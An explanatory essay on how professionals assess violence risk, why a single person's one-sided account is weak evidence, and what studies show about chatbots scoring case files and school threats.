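# Chatbot judgments of violence risk based on one side of a dispute

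## How professionals judge whether someone will be violent

A violence-risk judgment is a statement of how likely a person is to be violent, toward whom, and over what period. Psychiatrists make such judgments before they discharge a patient from a secure hospital, parole boards before they release a prisoner, and school staff after a pupil makes a threat. Families also make them, with less information, and some now ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbot then has only a one-sided account of a conflict, given by the asker, with no records and nothing from the person being described. Looking at how trained assessors work, and how often they are still wrong, helps show what anyone could conclude from such an account.

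In an invented case, a mother writes six sentences about her 17-year-old son. He has withdrawn from the family, punched a door, and watches videos about weapons, and during an argument he shouted "you'll be sorry". She asks, "Is he going to hurt someone?"

An answer could give her a probability, such as a 1 in 200 chance that he injures someone within a year. It could give a risk label, such as "high risk" or "dangerous", which sounds like a probability but leaves out the number, the victim and the period. It could judge the son morally, for example as abusive or manipulative towards her, which assigns blame for what he has already done but doesn't establish what he will do next month. Or it could offer advice for tonight, such as asking him what he meant once he has calmed down, locking away any gun, and calling a crisis line if he talks of hurting himself or anyone else.

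Advice, risk labels and probabilities are different things, though people often confuse them. Locking away a gun is sensible even if the chance of violence is tiny, so good advice doesn't need a good probability. A label also need not stand for any particular number. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an analysis of risk instruments in criminal justice, the "low", "medium" and "high" of many professional tools are not probabilities of reoffending and should not be read that way.

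### Three methods

The oldest method is unaided (or "unstructured") clinical judgment, in which a clinician meets the person, asks whatever seems relevant and forms an opinion. A psychiatrist might spend an hour asking the son about his sleep, his friends, the row and the videos, talk to his mother for ten minutes, and then weigh it all up. The method is quick, flexible and tailored to the individual. But no rule fixes which questions to ask or how much each answer counts, and the approach can vary between clinicians, or between two patients of the same clinician, as *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* points out. Clinicians also often disagree about the same patient and tend to notice what confirms their early impressions, according to *The impact of machine learning in predicting risk of violence* (Parmigiani, Barchielli and colleagues, 2022). *Evidence-based sentencing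 and scientific evidence* reports that false alarms did most to discredit the method in the 1970s and 1980s. The psychologist John Monahan, who reviewed the research in 1981, concluded that no more than one in three clinical predictions of violence came true.

Statistical scoring, which the field calls actuarial assessment, replaces the clinician's weighing of the facts with a fixed formula. Researchers start with a large group of people, usually offenders, whose later record they can look up. They find which facts known at the outset went along with later violence, and give each fact a number of points. An assessor adds up a new person's points and reads off a table what share of the original group with that score went on to offend. As in insurance, a fact can be used if it predicts the outcome, even if nobody can explain why. One widely used tool is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or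 VRAG, which its developers built using data on male Canadian prisoners and psychiatric inpatients. Its scores give rates for groups, not individuals, and its table doesn't cover people unlike those men, such as a 17-year-old who has punched a door.

Structured professional judgment sits between the two. A trained assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors, so that nothing important drops out, and then forms an overall view without a formula. The best-known example is the HCR-20, whose name stands for "historical, clinical, risk management" and whose 20 items fall under those three heads. *Risk factors for violence among female forensic inpatients with schizophrenia*, a study that used the current third version, sets them out by period:

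- Ten historical items cover past problems with violence, other antisocial behavior, relationships, employment, substance use, major mental disorder, personality disorder, trauma, violent attitudes, and response to treatment or supervision.
- Five clinical items cover the last six months: insight, violent thoughts or intent, symptoms of major mental disorder, instability, and again response to treatment or supervision.
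- Five risk-management items look six months ahead, to professional services and plans, living situation, personal support, response to treatment or supervision, and stress and coping.

The assessor marks each item as absent, possibly or partly present, or definitely present, and ends with a rating of low, moderate or high. There is no cut-off score. More items generally mean more risk, but the final step is a judgment. The tool is for people aged 18 to 65, as *The Factor Structure and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist‐Short Version* notes, so no assessor should use it on the son; for adolescents there is a separate instrument, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth. Still, it is instructive to hold the mother's message against the list. It bears, faintly, on four or five of the twenty items. It has nothing on whether he has ever hit anyone, whether he drinks, what has happened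 to him in the past, or how he is doing at school. Filling those gaps is most of the work, and a structured assessment can take hours. (Researchers have begun to try chatbots on the same framework, as Farber (2025) did in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*.)

Parmigiani and colleagues distinguish static risk factors, such as age or childhood offenses, from dynamic ones that can change, such as drinking or psychiatric symptoms. Static factors are most useful for predicting violence over the long term, and dynamic factors over the short term. A mother who is frightened tonight is asking about the short term, so her question is mainly about dynamic factors.

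### When the victim is the only source

Some tools are designed for partner violence, and one of them suggests that a one-sided account can be useful. Jacquelyn Campbell, a nursing researcher at Johns Hopkins University, created the Danger Assessment to estimate whether an abused woman's partner might kill her, using information from the woman alone. Messing and Campbell write in *The Use of Lethality Assessment in Domestic Violence Cases* that no other partner-violence tool both relies only on the woman's account and aims to predict a killing, though the Danger Assessment now has several versions. In *Risk Assessment Instruments for Intimate Partner Femicide*, Garcia-Vergara, Almeda and colleagues (2022) counted eight tools for predicting when men will kill or try to kill their female partners, most of them based on Campbell's.

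The woman first marks on a calendar when violence happened over the past year and how bad it was. Then she answers 20 yes-or-no questions. The strongest predictors of a killing or attempted killing are gun ownership, threats to kill or threats with a weapon, a recent separation, controlling behavior, a child who is not the abuser's, forced sex, and strangulation. The weighted score places her at one of four levels of danger: "variable," "increased," "severe," or "extreme." One question, about suicide, does not count toward the score. Campbell kept it because abuse raises a woman's risk of killing herself, and a "yes" should lead to help.

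Messing and Campbell report that a randomly chosen homicide victim would score higher than a randomly chosen assault victim 90% of the time, and that the "extreme" level produces only 2% false positives. However, Campbell designed the tool, and sorting women whose fate is already known is easier than forecasting. When researchers tested a five-question version on whether women suffered severe or near-lethal assault over roughly the next seven months, it correctly ranked only about 68% of pairs in which one woman was assaulted and the other was not. Abused women are also such a large group that a 2% false positive rate may wrongly flag more women than partners kill.

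Even so, the tool gets real information from one person. It probably works because the woman was there, everyone gets the same questions, the questions are about events rather than impressions, and researchers have compared other women's answers with what happened to them. The mother was also there for the row and the door. But she chose what to mention, and nobody seems to have followed up the sons of mothers who wrote similar messages.

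### Threats at school

School threat assessment is the closest professional procedure for a 17-year-old who has shouted something menacing. The University of Virginia developed one version, the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG), in 2001, and schools in several US states use it. If the son had shouted "you'll be sorry" at a classmate, a team of school staff would usually begin by interviewing him, the classmate and any witnesses. They would write down the exact words and what each person observed, and consider the circumstances and what he intended. Canyons School District's *CSTAG Quick Reference 2025* (2025), a working summary for school teams, lists this as the first step.

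If there was a threat, the team next asks whether it was "transient", meaning a joke, a figure of speech or a burst of anger that the people involved can easily resolve. The University of Virginia's *Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines* describes these two steps as triage, at the start of a five-step decision tree. A threat that does not resolve is "substantive", and the team then takes protective action and tries to deal with the underlying problem. The Florida Department of Education's *Forms for the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines* reports that in large samples, about 75% of cases are transient and fewer than 10% are very serious. Dewey Cornell, the psychologist behind the guidelines, says in his lecture slides *School Threat Assessment* (2022) that a good assessment avoids both over-reaction and under-reaction.

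The interviews in the first step provide collateral information, which is evidence from records or other people that an assessor uses to check one person's account. Assessors need it because the person giving the account may not know the relevant facts (a mother rarely sees her son at school), and fear or anger may affect what she remembers. The words she reports can also be ambiguous. "You'll be sorry" could be a threat to attack someone, a threat to move out, or a hint at suicide, so the assessor has to ask the boy and anyone else who heard it. Statistical scoring also depends on outside evidence, because the points come from criminal and hospital files, and an assessor can't calculate the score without access to them.

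An assessment that leaves out information can miss someone who goes on to kill. In 2013 a high school student in Colorado killed a fellow student and himself after a school team had assessed him as a "low-level risk". According to Daviess (2026) in *BTAM*, a review of what happens after school threat assessments, he had a significant history of threatening behavior, and the team did not consider all the available information.

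That review also gives some idea of how well the categories predict attacks. In two recent studies, each covering thousands of cases, about 10% of cases led to an attempted attack; two smaller studies found 2.5% and 17%. The rate was around 30% after threats the team had classed as very serious and 7% to 8% after transient ones. After serious threats, it was 22% in one of the large studies and 33% in the other. "Attempted attack" is a broad term, though. Of 234 attempts in one of the large studies, 57 were averted and 7 ended in serious injury.

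So the labels help predict violence, but no label rules it out. Daviess concludes that most of the students who attempted violence had been classified as "substantive", which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If three-quarters of cases are transient and 7% or 8% of those lead to an attempt, transient cases account for more than half of all attempts. Her recommendation that schools keep following up transient cases looks right either way.

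### What "accurate" means

The base rate is the share of boys who become violent within a given period, among all 17-year-old boys whose mothers could truthfully have written those six sentences, and nobody knows what it is. If an assessor flags some of these boys as dangerous, sensitivity is the share flagged among those who become violent, and specificity is the share not flagged among those who don't.

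Positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged boys who became violent. The mother needs this figure if someone tells her that her son is dangerous. It depends on both the base rate and the assessor's skill, so a method can flag nearly everyone who becomes violent and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

Calibration is how closely an assessor's stated probabilities match how often violence occurs. If an assessor gives each of many boys a 10% chance of becoming violent, about one in ten of them should become violent.

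Researchers most often report a different number, the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who became violent received a higher score from the tool than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. The AUC measures only ranking. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* that a tool can overstate everyone's risk and still rank people well.

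### How accurate the tools are

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples with 24,847 people from 13 countries. The tools designed to predict violence had a median AUC of 0.72. Assessors had rated 92% of the people who later offended violently as moderate or high risk (sensitivity), but they had also given those ratings to 64% of the people who did not (a specificity of 36%). In the typical sample, 41% of the people rated moderate or high risk went on to offend violently. Low ratings were right much more often, as 91% of the people who received one did not offend violently.

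Specificity was that poor partly because "moderate" ratings counted as flags. When Fazel and colleagues left the moderate group out, it rose to 72%. They concluded that the tools can roughly sort people into groups and are good at identifying those at low risk, but cannot safely determine what one individual will do. They also found that structured judgment did no worse than statistical scoring, and that both kinds of tool rank people about as well as the standard scores for heart disease do. The heart disease comparison is fair as far as it goes, but a false alarm about violence, unlike one about heart disease, can get someone locked up.

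Newer reviews have found similar results. Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025), in *The key role of base rates*, found median AUCs between 0.68 and 0.71 for four established tools. They also warn against relying on old base rates. The VRAG's developers built it on a group in which 31% were later violent, while recent reconviction rates for violent offenders range from 13% in Austria to 21% in Germany. Using a model, they estimate that 48% of the people the VRAG flags would be violent again at the old rate, compared with 23% at the Austrian rate. They recommend reading a score mainly as a rank against other offenders and treating the expected percentages with caution. They cite evidence that judges and mock jurors overestimate risk even when shown the actual rates.

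The balance between false alarms and misses is partly a design choice. The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment is a screening tool for front-line workers, and its makers wanted few misses. In Weber and colleagues' pooled figures, it correctly flags about four in five men who assault a partner again and wrongly flags about two in five who don't.

There is almost no evidence on calibration. Ogonah and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools used with patients leaving secure hospitals, and only one study reported it. The HCR-20 (in its older second version) and the VRAG both had a pooled AUC of 0.69. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, though they acknowledge that their criteria, which come from general medicine, may be too strict for this field. They also note that when a flagged patient stays non-violent, the flag may have been wrong or the supervision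 that followed may have worked, a problem that statistics can't easily fix.

The tools appear to be more accurate than a clinician's unaided opinion, though for a long time the evidence for this was weaker than people's confidence in it. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that none of the existing reviews had compared the two directly, that two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and that 89% had serious flaws. The follow-up, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), used only direct comparisons, from 31 studies with 45,673 judgments. The tools were more accurate for violent, sexual and general offending, even after corrections for study quality, and this finding seems about as settled as anything in this area.

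Machine learning on hospital records may do somewhat better. Parmigiani and colleagues found eight studies, three of them with AUCs above 0.80. The highest, 0.95, came from a study of 75 patients. A study of nearly 30,000 patients had an AUC of 0.78, which is probably closer to what a hospital should expect.

Nearly everyone in this research had already offended or was a psychiatric patient, and most were men. The son is neither, as far as anyone knows. Boys like him presumably have a much lower base rate of violence, and Fazel and colleagues expected positive predictive values to fall even in ordinary psychiatric care. So 41% probably overstates the chance that he would be violent if he were labelled "dangerous", even if a trained team with full records had applied the label.

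### The Goldwater rule

Psychiatrists have argued for sixty years about judging people they have not examined, mostly politicians. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. About 2,400 replied, and 1,189 of them said he was not, some with a diagnosis attached. Goldwater sued for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association added the "Goldwater rule" to its ethics code. Under the rule, psychiatrists may explain psychiatric matters to the public in general terms, but may not offer a professional opinion about a public figure without examining the person and getting proper authorization. In 2017 the ethics committee clarified that the rule covers opinions on a public figure's behavior and speech as well as diagnoses.

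Supporters of the rule argue that opinions from a distance are often wrong, hurt someone who never agreed to an assessment, and make psychiatry look political. One critic, Bandy Lee, the psychiatrist who edited *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump* (2017), argued that professionals who see a danger to the public have a duty to warn, and that judging dangerousness is different from diagnosing. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and two colleagues disputed the rule's premise that an interview is the best evidence. People can charm or lie their way through an interview, and records and acquaintances are often at least as informative.

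Lilienfeld's objection has considerable support. Ogonah and colleagues found that the ten historical items of the HCR-20, which an assessor can rate largely from files, predicted violence about as well as all twenty. American forensic psychiatrists may also give an opinion without an examination when one is not feasible, provided they say they did not examine the person and state the limits of their opinion. But this supports using many sources, such as the decades of footage, votes, lawsuits and former colleagues that a politician leaves. The only information about the son is six sentences that one person wrote after a row.

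As written, the rule doesn't cover chatbots or a 17-year-old who isn't a public figure. It also allows a psychiatrist to tell the mother, in general terms, what it can mean when a teenager withdraws and shouts "you'll be sorry", including that he may be thinking of hurting himself, and what she can do about it tonight.

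## What one person's account can show

A chatbot that receives the mother's message has six sentences to go on, and a short argument suggests that no verdict on her son could rest on them:

1. Serious violence is rare in most groups of people.
2. The asker chooses what to tell.
3. A frightened victim, a mistaken relative and someone with a grudge could all write the same words.
4. Nothing in the text shows which of them wrote it.

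If all of this is true, anyone who answers "yes, he is dangerous" will usually be wrong and won't know which of their answers are wrong. The argument works well for cases like the son's, but it is weaker for a woman whose husband has already beaten her, because repeat violence isn't rare among such men and women in her position predict it about as well as many formal tools do.

### How rare violence is

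Suppose someone could read accounts like the mother's and flag the dangerous people with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. These invented figures are generous, since most professional tools do worse even with full records. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 accounts in a group where 1% of people become violent and in one where 20% do.

| Per 1,000 people (illustrative) | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
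|---|---|---|
| Become violent | 10 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 7 | 140 |
| Missed | 3 | 60 |
| False flags | 198 | 160 |
| Positive predictive value | about 3% | about 47% |

In the low-risk group, 198 of the 205 people flagged are harmless. In the high-risk group, nearly half the flags are right, although the reader is no more skilled. Only 3 of the 795 unflagged people in the low-risk group become violent, but calling everybody in that group harmless would also be right 99% of the time. In the high-risk group, 60 of the 700 unflagged people become violent, or about one in twelve, so telling someone asking about a person in that group that she has nothing to worry about could be a serious mistake.

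Which column applies depends partly on what kind of violence the asker means. Killings are very rare. Police Professional's *Can we predict domestic homicide?* (2026) reports that partners or former partners killed 38 Australian women in 2024. Australia has about 27 million people. Because there are statistical limits on predicting killings directly, the review *Predicting wife assault* recommends estimating the risk of assault in general, then looking at the strongest warning signs of a killing if that is the worry.

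In *The Validity of Risk Assessments for Intimate Partner Violence*, Hanson, Helmus and Bourgon (2007) pooled 14 studies of 5,338 men who had assaulted a partner. Over an average follow-up of a little more than two years, 28% did so again. The true figure must be higher, since many assaults never come to light. *Revictimisation Across Types of Interpersonal Violence*, a more recent analysis that pooled studies following victims over time, puts the rate of renewed partner violence at 53%.

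The premise that violence is rare probably holds for teenage boys who punch doors but not for men who have recently beaten their wives. The asker's account may be the only evidence of which group the absent person belongs to, and a single checkable fact in it can matter more than the rest of the message. If a woman writes that her husband broke her wrist in March, and he did, the relevant base rate is above a quarter, even before any judgment of his character.

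### What selective telling does to the numbers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is how often it would turn up if the person were dangerous, divided by how often it would turn up if he were harmless. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the probability that he is dangerous.

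Suppose an observer with no stake in the family watched the son for a year and then wrote a report. If such observers wrote something as alarming as the mother's message about 60% of dangerous sons and 5% of harmless ones (these numbers are also invented), the likelihood ratio would be 12. An alarming report would then be useful evidence, raising the odds that the son is dangerous from 1:99 to 12:99, or the risk from 1% to about 11%.

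But the mother is writing after a row and picks the things that frightened her, rather than describing the whole year. Many parents of harmless teenagers could find six alarming sentences if they looked back far enough. If askers would tell such a story in 30% of the harmless cases, the ratio falls to 2 (60 divided by 30), and a 1% risk becomes only about 2%. The same account would raise a 20% risk to 33%. The more easily a harmless boy's mother could have written the same message, the weaker it is as evidence, even if every sentence in it is true.

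A reader who knew how askers choose what to tell could correct for it, but people seem to correct too little, even when they know that half the story is missing. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students short summaries of six legal disputes, including one in which a union representative sued a drugstore for having him arrested. Some students also read both sides' arguments, and others read only one side's. All of them then guessed how many of 20 jurors, who had read everything, sided with the plaintiff. Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 on average, and those who had read only the defendant's guessed 9.5. These students had read repeatedly in the instructions that the jurors knew more than they did, and the arguments contained no facts beyond those in the summaries.

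The students with one side were also more confident, giving narrower ranges around their guesses than the students with both sides, although their guesses were generally less accurate. Brenner and colleagues think that people take confidence from a story's coherence, and that one side's story is more coherent than two. As a remedy, they had some students say, before guessing, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. This cut the gap between the two groups from 7.1 jurors to 2.7.

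The students were predicting votes, which is very different from predicting violence. They also had a neutral summary that made the other side easy to guess. Someone reading the mother's message has no such summary, so a one-sided account could well sway them more.

Whoever asks the questions also shapes a person's account. Police in England and Wales ask victims of domestic abuse a standard list of questions, and Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023), in *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, found that the answers depended partly on which officer asked. The effect was largest for controlling behavior and smallest for physical injuries. Someone writing a first message to a chatbot hasn't been asked any questions, so unless the chatbot asks some, it has only the facts that person chose to include.

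### Three possible writers

The message about the son could come from a mother he has threatened before, an aunt who heard about the row secondhand, or a stepfather who wants him out of the house. It may still be evidence of risk despite that uncertainty. *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation* showed in three experiments that people tend to assume that if two explanations predict the evidence equally well, it supports neither. This is right only if exactly one of the explanations is true. A stepfather can want the boy gone and also have good reason to fear him, so signs of hostility are a reason to give his account less weight but don't show that it is false.

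Research on couples gives some idea of how different the absent person's version might be. In *How to Evaluate Reports of Intimate Partner Violence?*, Capinha, Rijo and colleagues (2024) studied 62 Portuguese couples in which the man was on probation for domestic violence against the woman, and questioned each partner separately. About a third of the men and a third of the women said he had physically assaulted her in the past year, but they were often not from the same couples. Only 71% of the couples gave matching answers, and 45% would have matched by chance.

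Going by the published percentages, at least one partner reported an assault in 30 couples, and both did in only 12 of them. In ten couples only the woman reported one, and in eight only the man did. Partners agreed even less on how many assaults there had been. The women reported about ten each on average, and the men about four. *Interpartner Agreement on Intimate Partner Violence Reports* (Capinha, Rijo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of 268 ordinary couples, also found better agreement on whether violence had happened than on how often.

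The eight men who admitted an assault that their partners did not report show that a one-sided account can leave violence out as well as exaggerate it. *Variability and validity of intimate partner violence reporting by couples in Tanzania* describes such omissions on a larger scale. Depending on the form of violence, between 52% and 87% of men denied violence that their partners reported, and between 25% and 60% of women said that violence their partners admitted hadn't happened.

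Hearing the other side would help, but it wouldn't settle much by itself, especially if the other side has something to lose. Capinha and colleagues suspect that memory and perception explain more of the disagreement than deliberate lying, though they accept that men on probation had a motive to leave things out. If the researchers are right, relatives who write to a chatbot are more often mistaken than hostile.

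Parents, teachers and children disagree to a similar degree when they rate the same child. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* cites a meta-analysis of 341 studies in which different people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For outward behavior, such as aggression, the average was 0.30. In a Chinese sample, *The validity, reliability and normative scores* found correlations for conduct problems of 0.31 between parents and teachers and 0.39 between parents and children. So when a mother rates her son as unusually aggressive, his teacher may well disagree.

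Two people can describe the same boy differently and both be right, because he can behave badly at home and well at school. Giannakopoulos and Prassou (2026), in *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence*, found correlations of about 0.33 between caregivers' and adolescents' ratings of attention problems and hyperactivity. They advise treating a disagreement as information about the setting rather than picking one person as the most accurate. Parents also don't generally report more problems than their children do. *Cross-informant ratings on emotional and behavioral problems in Nepali adolescents*, a survey of 1,904 adolescents, reports average problem scores of 34.5 from the adolescents themselves, 24.1 from their parents and 20.2 from their teachers. Those parents were filling in a questionnaire, though, so their ratings may not show how a parent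 would describe a child who had just punched a door in front of them.

This research also shows that the text gives some indication of how reliable an account is, because people agree more about some things than others. In *Patterns of agreement between children and parents in SDQ subscales*, parents and children agreed closely on whether the child was a victim of bullying (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and hardly at all on whether the child worried a lot (0.19). The Portuguese couples nearly all agreed on whether the man had ever assaulted the woman, and the English and Welsh victims' answers varied least when they were asked about injuries. A message that lists visible events with dates therefore deserves more weight than one that says someone is "manipulative" or "getting worse", although a person who means to deceive can invent events and dates.

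### When abused women predict

One-sided accounts are hardest to dismiss when they come from abused women. These women often know things about their partners that aren't in any file, and researchers have compared their predictions with what later happened.

For *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study* (2005), Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues interviewed 1,307 women in New York and Los Angeles, most of whom they found through family courts, a sheriff's department and shelters. Each woman rated how likely her partner was to assault her again and how likely he was to hurt her seriously. The women also answered questions from formal risk tools, four of which the study tested. About nine months later, the interviewers reached 782 of the women again.

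The women's own ratings had an AUC of 0.60 for any new assault and 0.61 for a severe one. The Danger Assessment did somewhat better, at 0.64 and 0.67. The other three tools did worse than the women, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.55 for any assault and between 0.54 and 0.60 for severe ones. American probation departments had routinely used two of these three tools.

Other research has found that women predict repeat assault by a partner about as well as formal tools do. Hanson and colleagues compared the average risk ratings that each method gave to men who assaulted a partner again and men who didn't. The gap was 0.36 standard deviations for women's judgments, 0.36 for structured professional judgment and 0.40 for scales made for partner violence. A larger meta-analysis of 50 studies by van der Put, Gubbels and Assink (2019) also found that tools made for domestic violence did about as well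 as victims' ratings. Tools and victims' ratings seem to work better together. *Battered women's perceptions of risk versus risk factors and instruments* (Gondolf and Heckert, 2004) found that women's perceptions significantly improved the prediction of repeat assault, and Holdford, Moore and Connor-Smith (2011) report that combining a structured tool with the victim's own assessment predicts better than either alone.

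This is a real objection to the argument, but being "as good as the tools" is a low standard here. In the American field test, about 18% of the women suffered a severe assault during the follow-up. The figure was 25% among those who had rated the danger as high and 13% among those who had rated it as low. Roehl and colleagues' sensitivity and specificity for a high rating give a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which is weaker than the invented ratio of 2 above. It would raise a base rate of 1% to only 1.4%, and the 28% base rate for men assaulting a partner again to about 36%.

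The study may understate how well the women predicted assaults, because women in danger took precautions. Of those in the Danger Assessment's top category, 41% went somewhere their partner couldn't find them, compared with 7% in the lowest. If that prevented assaults, correct predictions would look like false alarms. But the same woman supplied both the prediction and, months later, the report of what he had done, which could make the two match too well. The women's ratings had no relationship with arrest records, which were the independent check. Police had arrested only 5% to 7% of the men for domestic violence during the follow-up, so this is weak evidence either way.

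*Intimate Partner Violence Victims' Accuracy in Assessing Their Risk of Re-abuse* (Cattaneo, Bell and colleagues, 2007) compared 246 women's predictions with what they reported 18 months later. The women did better than chance, but they were as likely to underestimate the danger as to overestimate it. They underestimated it more often when their partner drank heavily or used drugs. An 11-city study cited by Roehl and colleagues found that only about half of the women whose partners killed or tried to kill them had judged the risk accurately. If a woman seems calm when she describes a dispute to a chatbot, that is therefore poor evidence that she is safe.

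The same women's answers to the Danger Assessment's fixed questions were somewhat more informative. In those months, 2 of the 67 women in its lowest category (3%) suffered a severe assault, compared with roughly 30% of those in its highest. Low ratings were again more reliable than high ones, since about 70% of the women in the highest category suffered no severe assault.

*Lizzy* describes a newer German tool that uses women's answers to six questions to predict physical abuse over the following three months. Its AUC was 0.85, far higher than those of the older tools. But its developers tested it on a national survey in which most women had reported no abuse, and ranking people by risk is easier when many of them are clearly at low risk.

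It isn't clear how far these findings apply to a chatbot. Most of the women in these studies had already suffered violence from the man whose behavior they were predicting, and they spoke in confidence to researchers who could do nothing to him. A parent in a custody dispute has different incentives. More importantly, a woman's forecast draws on years of living with someone, including things she may never put into words, while a stranger has only her message. These findings are a good reason for a chatbot to ask how afraid she is and what she expects him to do, and to take her answer seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust the chatbot's own forecast.

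### Believing someone enough to help her

Roehl and colleagues describe Galina Komar, who told a judge that her ex-boyfriend would kill her. He had assaulted her and was stalking her, but there were no new charges and the judge released him. He tracked her down at work and shot her and himself. The judge said afterwards that the case looked no different from hundreds of other misdemeanor assaults that hadn't ended in murder.

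The judge may well have been right about that. But a case can look like hundreds of others and still call for protection, because how sure one needs to be depends on what one is about to do. If acting needlessly has a certain cost, and failing to act when the danger is real has a larger one, it makes sense to act once the probability passes

cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

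If locking away a gun unnecessarily is a thousandth as bad as leaving it out when the boy is dangerous, the mother should lock it away when the risk is above about 0.1%. If telling his school he is dangerous when he isn't is a tenth as bad as keeping quiet when he is, the school should be told only when the risk is above about 9%. These ratios are invented and people will disagree about them, but under them the 2% risk calculated earlier justifies locking up the gun and does not justify telling the school that the boy is dangerous.

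The University of Michigan's *Battered women are good predictors of future abuse* describes a study of 177 women. Four months later, nearly all who had expected no further severe violence were right, as were most of those who had strongly expected it. Richard Tolman, one of the researchers, said that a survivor's prediction of danger "must be taken seriously" even when other markers show no risk. His colleague Daniel Saunders added that using more than one source is better. *Predicting Levels of Abuse and Reassault Among Batterer Program Participants*, a report on 840 men and their partners, recommends that professionals ask women for their appraisals of risk and heed them, and also warns that the "high-risk" men are not easy to identify.

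Believing an asker enough to help her mostly means offering her things she can accept or refuse, such as a safety plan, a hotline number or a place to stay. Labelling the other person dangerous, however, judges someone who isn't there to respond, and it can also hurt the asker. Roehl and colleagues warn that an overzealous response can disrupt the lives of victims and their children, and can discourage women from asking for help again.

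## What chatbots answer when asked if someone is dangerous

No published study seems to have directly tested the mother's question by giving chatbots short accounts written by relatives, asking whether the person described will be violent, and comparing the answers with what that person later did. Researchers have instead tried chatbots on related tasks, such as scoring case files, recognizing abuse in a victim's story, and advising people who are unhappy with a partner.

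Tests of how chatbots handle a crisis tend to assume that the person typing is the one at risk. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested five models on 2,046 messages of the kind people send when in distress. One of their six crisis categories, "violent thoughts", is for users who themselves have urges to hurt someone. A mother who fears what her son might do doesn't clearly fit any of the six.

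Some related studies use forced ratings, in which the model must return a score or a category. Others let it answer freely, so it can decline to judge, ask a question or move on to practical advice. Comparing the two kinds of study suggests, though less strongly than it first appears, that chatbots overrate danger when they have to give a number and hedge when someone asks for advice. If that were true, the answer the mother got would depend heavily on how she worded her question.

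### Scores for case files and threats

Farber's comparison of chatbots and criminologists comes closest to a test of violence prediction. Farber invented ten case reports, modelled on patterns in real ones, and had experienced criminologists check that they were realistic. Three criminologists, each with at least eight years' experience and a current HCR-20 certificate, rated every case from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). The most advanced versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini available in September 2024 rated the same cases on the same scale. Farber asked the models to act as a clinical criminologist, but didn't include the HCR-20 manual in the prompt.

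The criminologists gave an average rating of 2.8 and the chatbots 3.4. Each chatbot's average (3.2 for Gemini, 3.3 for ChatGPT and 3.6 for Claude) was higher than any of the three criminologists', which ranged from 2.7 to 2.9. The chatbots also agreed with one another more than the criminologists did (0.79 against 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Much of the difference seems to come from how the two groups treated past violence. Across the ten cases, the chatbots mentioned it 7.3 times on average and the criminologists 4.3 times. In one case, a criminologist gave weight to six months of better impulse control, while Claude took the patient's history as a sign of further violence. The chatbots also recommended intensive treatment more often and a gradual return to the community less often. Farber's explanation is that language models easily pick up past violence because reports state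 it as a plain fact, whereas a change in motivation is vaguer and depends on context.

None of this shows that the chatbots were wrong. The people in the reports are fictional, so nobody can check whether they became violent, and Farber accepts that the criminologists may have been too optimistic. There is some reason to suspect that the chatbots overestimated the risk. Fazel and colleagues' review showed that human assessors already flag many people who never become violent, and scoring even higher than they do would mostly add false alarms. But the three criminologists may not resemble the assessors in that review. The study is also tiny, and some of its figures can't be right. For example, 15% of the criminologists' 30 ratings are listed as "low", which would be 4.5 ratings.

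It isn't clear without testing whether chatbots would score the mother's son high or low. The chatbots in this study had full reports, with histories of violence, drug use and psychiatric problems. If they scored high because they relied on recorded history, they might score her son lower than a criminologist would, since her message describes him hitting only a door. Or they might treat the door and the weapons videos as his history and score him high.

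School threats are closer to her situation. The podcast episode *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?* summarizes Riedman's doctoral dissertation on the subject. He gave six invented threats, based on 1,000 real ones, to six leading language models that the summary doesn't name. In an earlier study, 245 police officers had rated the severity of the same threats. The models' average ratings were within one point of the officers' average, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the models' ratings varied less than the officers' did.

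This measures agreement with police officers, which Riedman calls accuracy, but the officers could all be wrong in the same direction. The one-point margin is also generous. If the two scales are similar, the gap of 0.6 in Farber's study would have fallen within it. A test with six scenarios could also easily miss a real difference. Riedman suggests that models could work alongside human assessors, or alone in schools that have no trained staff. Using models alone goes well beyond his evidence, because a school threat assessment starts with interviews of the pupil and the witnesses, and neither the officers nor the models could interview anyone.

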